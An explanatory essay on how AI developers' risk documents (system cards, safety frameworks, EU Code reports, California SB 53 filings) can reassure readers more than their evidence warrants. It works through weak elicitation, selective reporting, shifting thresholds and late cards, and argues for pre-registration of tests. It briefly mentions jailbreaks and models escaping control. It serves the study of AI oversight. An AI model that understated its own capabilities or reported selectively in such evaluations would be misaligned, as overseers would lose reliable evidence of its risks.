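# How to design AI risk disclosures so that they do not falsely reassure

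## How can an AI risk document reassure more than it should?

The companies that build the most capable AI models are also the main public source of information about the dangers of those models. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might work against its developers' intentions. A risk document is any account they publish of what they found and how they manage the risks. Most of these documents accompany a model that the company has already decided to release, so they usually conclude that the model falls below the level of concern or that the safeguards are good enough. That conclusion may well be right, but a document can make readers more confident in it than the evidence justifies, even if every sentence in the document is true.

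### Who writes risk documents, and who reads them

A framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it assesses, which levels of danger call for stronger safeguards or a halt, and what it will do on reaching one. Companies began to publish frameworks in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have done so. In the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, which grades nine developers, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework.

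A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards in place. Anthropic now also publishes a company-wide report that covers all its models, including those it runs only internally, and gives an overall rating for each danger. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February, and the company plans one every three to six months. Some risk documents are now a legal matter too. Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send a Model Report to the European AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model.

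An AI risk document can do well at building public trust while doing badly at letting third parties scrutinise its methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists these as the two purposes of publication. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that developers typically publish scores and summaries but too little else for an outsider to rerun the test. Officials, corporate buyers, researchers and journalists all use these documents, and the 2026 paper defines a frontier safety claim partly by its likely use in governance, standards or procurement.

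### What a test score tells a reader

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. It writes 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong and gives them to trained biologists, who answer 60 correctly on average. It adopts 60 as its threshold, the score at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. The model answers 45 correctly, which is below the threshold.

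The developer, however, asked each question once and gave the model no search tool. When the model can search the literature and make several attempts, it answers 70. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and in this example elicitation alone determines whether the model scores above or below the threshold. A system card with the entry "45, threshold 60" would be accurate, but it would give readers very little information about what a persistent amateur could get out of the model.

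### The gap between warranted and actual confidence

Misleading reassurance occurs when a reader is more confident that a model is acceptably safe than the underlying evidence supports. Because it depends on the reader's confidence as well as the evidence, the same system card may mislead a purchasing manager but not a specialist.

Some invented figures show how large the gap can get. Before anyone reads anything, the chance that a model is safe is 80%. If the model is safe, a reassuring report appears 95% of the time. If it is unsafe, a reassuring report still appears 70% of the time, because the tests are weak or the developer has described them kindly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the warranted confidence:

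P(safe, given a reassuring report) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.76 / 0.90 ≈ 84%

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. If 76 of the safe models and 14 of the unsafe ones get reassuring reports, then 76 of the 90 reassuring reports are deserved.

A reader who thinks the tests are good may assume that only 20% of unsafe models would pass. This reader expects 4 unsafe models to pass instead of 14, and so is 95% confident (76 out of 80) that a model that passes is safe. The reader thinks about one reassuring report in 20 is wrong, when the true figure is nearer one in six. Nobody has lied to this reader, who has only underestimated how easily an unsafe model could have earned the same report.

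The better way to close this gap is for the developer to improve its tests until only 20% of unsafe models pass, which would make the reader's 95% correct. The reader could instead learn the true false-pass rate and lower their estimate to 84%. That estimate would be accurate, but it is hardly higher than the 80% with which everyone started, so the document is nearly worthless as evidence, however carefully people read it. Readers can also trust a document too little, since someone who assumes that every model passes will stay at 80% even when the tests are excellent. In practice nobody publishes a false-pass rate, so readers have to guess it from the details of the method, and missing details therefore cause much of the error.

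### Six routes to the gap

Each of the following problems either makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass or hides from the reader how easy it was to pass. Reformers have proposed a design feature to counter each one, and some developers and legislators have adopted these features.

| Route | What goes wrong | Feature meant to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria chosen after the result | The developer decides what counts as passing with the score already in view | Pre-registration: a dated record of the test, the passing criterion and the analysis, made before any result |
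| Selective reporting | The developer publishes the comfortable results and omits others | A standard reporting template, in which a gap shows |
| Weak elicitation or undefined baselines | A low score reflects a half-hearted test, or a comparison with unspecified "humans" | Template entries on method; tests by an independent external evaluator |
| Conclusions that outrun the tests | The results are sound but do not support the verdict | Independent sign-off: an outside body states whether the conclusion follows from evidence it has examined |
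| Undisclosed limits | The developer omits a weakness, or does not know of it | Required statements of limitations; whistleblower channels |
| Stale or late documents | The document describes an earlier situation, or arrives after people have acted | Deadlines and duties to update |

Penalties for false statements are supposed to stand behind all of these features.

Developers leave themselves considerable discretion over their criteria. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is candid, and probably true in a field where tests become outdated quickly, but it means that someone will make the decision after seeing the results. Thresholds also change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters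 off*, an account of the company's August 2026 risk report, the threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such actors significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader who sees only "threshold not met" will not guess that the old wording might have led to a different conclusion.

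Selective reporting can reassure readers too much, sometimes in subtle ways. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, describes developers who report results only for models with the safeguards switched on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards. More broadly, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that 100 model cards included technical categories of information more than 90% of the time, while they often included safety-critical ones less than half the time.

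Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Meta had ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in a model based on its own tests, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then allowed the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show how far elicitation can move a score but not how often it does. Meta's model did turn out to lack dangerous hacking abilities, but a reader of the original document could not have known that Meta's argument for this conclusion was bad. Undefined baselines cause a similar problem. McCaslin and colleagues mention the phrase "above human average",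 whose meaning depends on whether the humans were virologists or students.

A risk document can reassure more than it should by stating a conclusion it does not adequately support. OpenAI's biology tests on its o3 model, released in April 2025, are one example. By Stein-Perlman's account, the company published four results. On one test the model scored so high that the test was close to useless, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nonetheless placed the model just short of its high-risk threshold and did not explain what result would have put it over. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

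An AI risk document can reassure more than it should by leaving out the limits of its evaluations. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access to the model they had. Sometimes a later document omits a limit that an earlier one disclosed. In the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered a biology test a valid way to rule out danger, but Stein-Perlman did not find that warning repeated in the Claude 4 card.

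A risk document can also falsely reassure because of limitations that the developer itself has missed. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reports that, at the time, the filters that block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models to produce training feedback. The lapse lasted eleven months and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's staff later searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse, and judged it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk. The company still revised its February rating retrospectively from very low to low, and added that other such faults had become more likely. By Anthropic's own later estimate, then, readers who trusted the February rating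 were overconfident. A list of known limitations would not have helped them, because the people drafting the report had not considered those platforms.

A risk document can also reassure more than it should when it is out of date. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Anyone still relying on an older pledge is more reassured than the current text justifies. A system card can also be out of date because it relies on another document that is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall on catastrophic risks that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. That comparison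 is only as reliable as the latest assessment of the more capable model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a card that came after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. Google had voluntarily promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. On 2 April, a spokesperson told *Fortune* magazine that the model had been tested before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the documentation had still not appeared.

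Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived about three weeks after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report his two guesses at the reason. Either Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had finished them and had a new policy of withholding the results until full release. Outsiders could not tell which, although the two situations have very different implications for safety. Google rejected the charge of broken promises as "inaccurate". It described the release as a preview and promised a fuller technical report with the final version.

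That longer report seems to have come in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been among those checking the model. In April, Google's spokesperson had left unanswered the question of whether the institute was involved.

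Google's bare statement that it had done the tests reassured people. The missing document alone would not have, and a wary reader would have taken it as a bad sign. A business that adopted the model in its first weeks had only that statement and no results, and a later report could not inform a decision it had already made. Meta's card for Llama 4 was similarly thin, and OpenAI also published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. Google's practice has since improved, and by December 2025 *AI Transparency Atlas* listed detailed sections on safety evaluations and frontier safety in the documentation for Gemini 3.

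### The AI Agent Index

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one model from one company, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as browsing, shopping or writing software with little supervision. The index has 45 fields for public information on each agent, or 1,350 in all. In the current edition, 227 fields have no public information. (An earlier count, reported in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, was 198.) The gaps are concentrated in two categories, safety and how the agents interact with other websites and systems. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) are empty, compared with 17% of all fields.

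Developers disclose safety commitments more often than safety results. Half of the 30 agents come with a reference to a published safety framework, but only five come with any internal safety results, seven with any information on third-party testing, and four with a system card for the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues call this "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which developers publicise high-level safety commitments but disclose the evidence selectively. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Staufer adds that many developers cover the underlying language model but say little about the agent built on top. The agent's tools, memory and permissions affect its behaviour, so a customer who assumes the model's results cover the agent is relying on a conclusion that nobody tested.

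The index is limited evidence here because it records what developers made public, not what readers believed. An empty field may also mean that a company ran a test but did not publish it. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The largest developers disclosed much more than the rest, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is closer to the typical case. Its customers can read that a security firm tried to break into the product, but not how the firm did so or what it found.

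## What must developers publish under the EU Code and California's SB 53?

Most of the disclosure gaps recorded in the AI Agent Index were legal, because companies could largely decide what to disclose. Two sets of rules have narrowed that freedom for companies that train the largest models. The first is the EU's AI Act, which has imposed safety duties on these companies since August 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to meet those duties. The second is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

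The EU Code requires developers to send a long, unredacted report to a regulator, but the public may receive nothing. SB 53 requires them to publish a much shorter account online by the day of release. State officials receive little more than that about a model's risks, apart from confidential summaries on models used inside the company.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
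| Legal status | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act | State statute |
| Who must report | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on "large" ones, with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Framework | To the AI Office, within five business days of internal approval | On the company's website; material changes within 30 days |
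| Report on each model | Model Report to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Transparency report on the company's website, at or before release |
| Updates | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A new transparency report for each substantially modified model; yearly review of the framework |
| Internal use | No Model Report until release | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default |
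| What the public gets | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" | The framework and the transparency report, with permitted redactions |

### What a signature on the Code is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing offers a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's official page on the scheme, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

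That page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are absent. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign before the first list came out. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much safety reporting the Code will produce, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

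Signing the Code also carries less legal weight than a customer might suppose. The Commission has endorsed the Code as an adequate tool, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. European standards bodies write these technical norms at the Commission's request, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A company that advertises itself as a signatory has promised to follow the Code, which is different from having a regulator's approval.

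### Which companies and which dangers

Both regimes classify models by the number of operations used to train them, because this is easier to measure than risk. California's threshold is ten times higher than Europe's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the European presumption but outside SB 53. California counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

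Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has revenue below $500 million a year must publish only a basic transparency report. The report gives a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. Because the revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year, a well-funded start-up with no sales could train the most capable model in the world and comply without publishing any safety test results. A reader who knows only that the company "published its SB 53 report" could easily assume that the report includes them. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

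SB 53 also covers fewer dangers than the European duties. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), summarising a Commission statement, lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks the European duties cover, alongside cybersecurity and loss of control. A developer reporting under SB 53 can therefore properly conclude that catastrophic risk is low while leaving out a model's ability to manipulate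 people.

Neither regime does much about the gap that Staufer and colleagues found between models and the agents built on them. The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not AI systems, though it calls for developers to consider the software a model will foreseeably be built into. SB 53 applies to whoever trained the frontier model. A business that builds a shopping agent on another company's model usually has no obligations under either.

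### What the AI Office receives, and when

Suppose a signatory plans to release its first model with systemic risk in Europe on Monday 1 March 2027. Its management must approve the framework by 15 February, two weeks before the release, or within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, whichever comes first. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office the full text.

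The Model Report is due by 1 March. In it, the company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and supply the evidence, including the results of all relevant evaluations. It must also outline for the AI Office how it plans to develop the model over the following six months. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires.

The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late (in this example, until 22 March) if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the argument that the risks are acceptable and any news that changes the wider risk picture, but it can leave out the test results and the account of how the company obtained them. The model may therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator receives most of the evidence for the company's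 conclusion.

The Code requires a company to submit its report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not require the company to wait for a response before releasing the model. "The AI Office has the report" therefore means that officials can read it, but they may not have read it or agreed with it.

The Code has more thorough rules for outdated documents. A company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for safety, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or better testing methods. If the company deliberately makes a change to the model that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model's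 abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the company's range within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The exception for unchanged models leaves a small gap, because people may find new ways to misuse a model that has not changed. The general duty to update should cover such cases, but only if the company notices the new misuse.

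### What Europeans can read

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Each company initially decides whether and how far publication is necessary. It may also remove material to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

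There is a decent case for this arrangement. A company can give a regulator details of a biological test that it could not responsibly publish, and it may be franker about weaknesses when competitors and journalists cannot read the report. But outside researchers cannot spot a bad argument in a report that only the regulator sees, and a buyer has to guess from the regulator's silence whether the regulator is satisfied. That guess may be a good one if the AI Office reads the reports closely and acts on what it finds. For the first year, though, the office could not have acted with much force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the duties began on 2 August 2025 but that the Commission's enforcement actions, such as demands for information or access to models, would start only a year later.

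In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as AI in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the date for enforcing them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

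### What California puts on the web, and what it keeps confidential

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is better than silent revision, but the public version can be out of date for up to 30 days. A company could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 2 March and leave the old version public until the end of the month.

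Developers get no such grace period for the transparency report, which they must publish before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results in the report, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

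If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google would have had difficulty releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google called the release a preview, but the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, and exempts only access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. A preview that anyone can use for ordinary work seems to meet that definition, though a company might argue that it was gathering test data. The six-page card Google eventually published would not necessarily have been too short, because the law requires only summaries.

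Companies also use their most capable models internally, sometimes for months, before the public hears of them. SB 53 requires reporting on this internal use, whereas the Code's deadline is tied to a model's release. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

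These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The statute requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents and to publish anonymised figures about them every year from 2027, but it does not require either step for the internal-use summaries. The clause that lets officials pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government does not mention the summaries either. A developer could therefore submit a worrying summary on time, as the law requires, without the office reviewing it or passing it on.

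*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53's method as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The statute develops the companies' role well, but the officials who are meant to verify the claims mostly receive summaries that the companies wrote. The report accepts that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

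### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 follows a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and send the attorney general an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive.

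Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2024. He objected in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then turned to a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended the approach that Carnegie calls "trust but verify". SB 53 began as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the transparency duties that summer, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

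The final law omits the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the signed annual statement. Earlier drafts of SB 53 itself required independent audits, but legislators removed them before the final vote. In place of audits, the law requires developers to disclose how far third parties were involved, and a company can comply by stating that they were not. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model that it has publicly described as dangerous if its own framework allows the release.

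Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which he signed, because SB 53 kept a threshold based on computing power. The objection is somewhat weaker there, since SB 1047 would have implied to the public that the state had forbidden the worst releases, while SB 53 offers the public only information. The California Legislature's findings were fairly modest, stating that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient across developers.

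### New York and Illinois

New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's text. It is still stricter in places. A large developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days, and the law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and issue annual reports. A dedicated office might read the filings more critically than California's emergency agency, which has many other duties, but the law's main provisions don't take effect until January 2027.

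Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups that law with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while preserving some state powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

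A more specific threat is the draft Great American AI Act, which two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in June. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the federal requirements for frontier models that the draft would put in their place. On 23 July the sponsors introduced part of the package as a separate bill, which a release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents as a national framework for advanced models.

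Senators have been negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a draft that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government stop a release, subject to challenge in court. It too would override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

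SB 53 gives way to federal law only where federal law pre-empts it. For incident reports, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of the state's, but SB 53 allows no such substitution for the framework or the transparency report. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing its own publication duty, Americans would again depend on whatever companies chose to release, plus any summary that a company judged "necessary" under the EU Code.

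## Does fixing the test criteria in advance prevent convenient results?

The EU Code and SB 53 can require a developer to report its test results, but the developer still designs most of the tests. If it makes some design choices after seeing the scores, it can reach a reassuring verdict on a dangerous model without misstating any numbers. Medicine and psychology usually address this problem with pre-registration, in which researchers record a dated plan before anyone sees a result. Pre-registration can stop a developer from picking the most reassuring test afterwards if someone checks, but it doesn't fix a test that was too weak to begin with.

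### What a developer would write down

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into company networks without expert help. Before running the test, it fills in a record along these lines:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk claim | The model cannot reliably break into an ordinary company network on its own |
| Task set | 50 simulated break-ins, in a fixed version |
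| Elicitation effort | Safeguards off, standard hacking software, up to eight hours per task |
| Passing score | A success rate below 40% counts as reassuring |
| Analysis | One attempt per task; tasks the model refuses do not count towards the total |
| Decision | Below 40%, release with ordinary safeguards; otherwise, no release until stronger ones are in place |

The developer then dates the record and gives it to someone who can later confirm its date and contents. It runs the test only after doing this. When it reports the result, it also publishes or hands over the record and lists every departure from it, including harmless ones.

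The line about refusals can decide whether the model passes. Suppose the model completes 18 tasks, fails 22 and refuses 10. If the developer counts refusals as failures, the score is 18 out of 50, or 36%, and the model passes. If it leaves them out, the score is 18 out of 40, or 45%, and the model does not pass. Either rule is defensible, so the developer should choose one before it knows which is more convenient. For this reason, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which offers a template for researchers, requires them to decide in advance how to treat refused and malformed answers.

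Under the same template, researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often good preparation. But a developer that has tested a model informally for weeks may already know which version of the test the model fails, so a record filed at that point proves less than one filed earlier.

Honest experiments can also depart from their plans. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports a machine-learning experiment with sixty training runs. The researchers archived their protocol with a third party and planned to evaluate nothing until all sixty runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it finished, so they saw outcomes early. They also corrected a denominator, from 1,224 to 2,448, after the evaluation but before the verdict. They disclosed both departures and conceded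 that the intended protection against seeing results early had failed. Readers may trust the findings a little less, but they can make that judgment only because the plan and the departures are both on record.

### How a sealed record works

Publishing the full record of a test for biological weapons risk could be dangerous, because it might reveal which steps in making a pathogen the developer considers hardest and how the developer expects a model to get past them. A developer can keep these details private by filing the record with a regulator or by publishing only a cryptographic hash of it.

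A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, the smallest edit produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. The developer posts the string before the test. Months later it shows the file to an auditor, who runs the function on it again. If the strings match, the developer has not altered the file since it posted the string.

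*Located but Not Releasable* (2026), another machine-learning paper, describes this procedure in use. Before each measurement, the researchers hashed and archived a file containing their thresholds, test sets, statistics and the wording of the claim they would make for each possible outcome. Three early tests missed their thresholds. The researchers reported the failures and used them to design the next stage.

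The paper used the old hash function MD5, which would be a poor choice for a developer that outsiders have reason to distrust. Cryptographers have long known how to construct two files with the same MD5 string, so a dishonest developer could prepare a strict protocol and a lenient one, post the string they share, and later produce whichever suited it. Newer functions such as SHA-256 were designed to resist this. The developer also needs to add a long random string to a short record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could hash "passing score 35%", "passing score 40%" and so on until one matched.

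Even with a sound hash, a developer could post hashes of five different protocols and later reveal only the one that gave a good result. To prevent this, whoever runs the register has to number every entry and insist on seeing all of them. A regulator that holds the actual records can do this more easily. It can also object beforehand that a test is too weak, which nobody can tell from a hash. The AI Office already receives unredacted Model Reports, so receiving the test plans a few weeks earlier would not be a large change.

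### What a free choice of tests does to the error rate

Suppose the model in the example can really complete 45% of such tasks, so an accurate test would put it over the 40% line. On any particular 50 tasks, it will do somewhat better or worse than that by luck. The test reassures falsely if the model completes 19 or fewer. If the tasks are independent and every one is answered, the binomial formula gives the chance:

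P(19 or fewer successes) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(50−k), for k from 0 to 19, ≈ 20%

Now suppose the developer has five versions of the test, with different prompts, tools or selections of tasks, and can report whichever it likes. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one reassures falsely is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)^5 ≈ 67%

This can happen without anyone cheating. The team could honestly believe that the third version was the fairest and have a decent argument for it, but they would have been less likely to look for that argument if the first version had given a low score.

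Real variants usually overlap, so their results tend to be correlated. If all five always agreed, choosing among them would make no difference and the error rate would stay at 20%. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the rate would be roughly 48%, using a normal approximation. The 67% figure therefore applies to five unrelated variants, and a developer that only rewords its prompt five times should expect a lower rate.

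Reporting only the best of several tests also considerably reduces how confident a reader should be that a model is safe. Suppose that 80% of models are safe, as assumed earlier, and that a safe model completes 30% of the tasks and an unsafe one 45%. A pass on a single registered test then warrants about 95% confidence that the model is safe, compared with about 86% for a pass on the best of five independent tests. The published score could be the same in both cases, so a reader who didn't know about the other four tests would have no reason to use the lower figure.

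Pre-registration brings the error rate in this example from 67% back to 20%. That is a large improvement, but one dangerous model in five would still pass. To do better, the developer needs more tasks or a stricter line:

| Test of a model that truly succeeds on 45% of tasks | False reassurance, one registered test | Best of five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, pass below 40% | 20% | 67% |
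| 200 tasks, pass below 40% | 7% | 30% |
| 500 tasks, pass below 40% | 1% | 5% |
| 50 tasks, pass below 30% | 1% | 5% |

The stricter line adds little work for the tester but can burden the developer. A safe model with a true completion rate of 30% would pass the strict 50-task test only 45% of the time, so more than half of such models would face an unnecessary delay. The 500-task test would pass nearly all of them. But good tasks take a long time to write, particularly in biology, and a large set of unrealistic tasks would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong ability.

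All of these figures are based on a fixed completion rate of 45%, but that rate partly depends on elicitation. If the developer uses a poor prompt and no tools, the same dangerous model might complete only 30% of the tasks, and it would then pass the original test about 92% of the time. Pre-registering the test would not prevent this. The elicitation effort therefore belongs in the record, so that an outsider can at least see whether it was weak.

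### What happened when medicine and psychology tried it

No one seems to have published a comparison of registered and unregistered AI safety tests, so the best evidence comes from other fields. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did.

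Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer measure a dozen outcomes and build the paper around the one that improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if those researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, the share of successful trials might have been about the same as before 2000.

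That is a good reason to suspect that registration mattered, but every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Routine heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations, such as whether later trials more often compared a drug with an effective alternative instead of a placebo, and found little difference. They explicitly decline to call the relationship causal.

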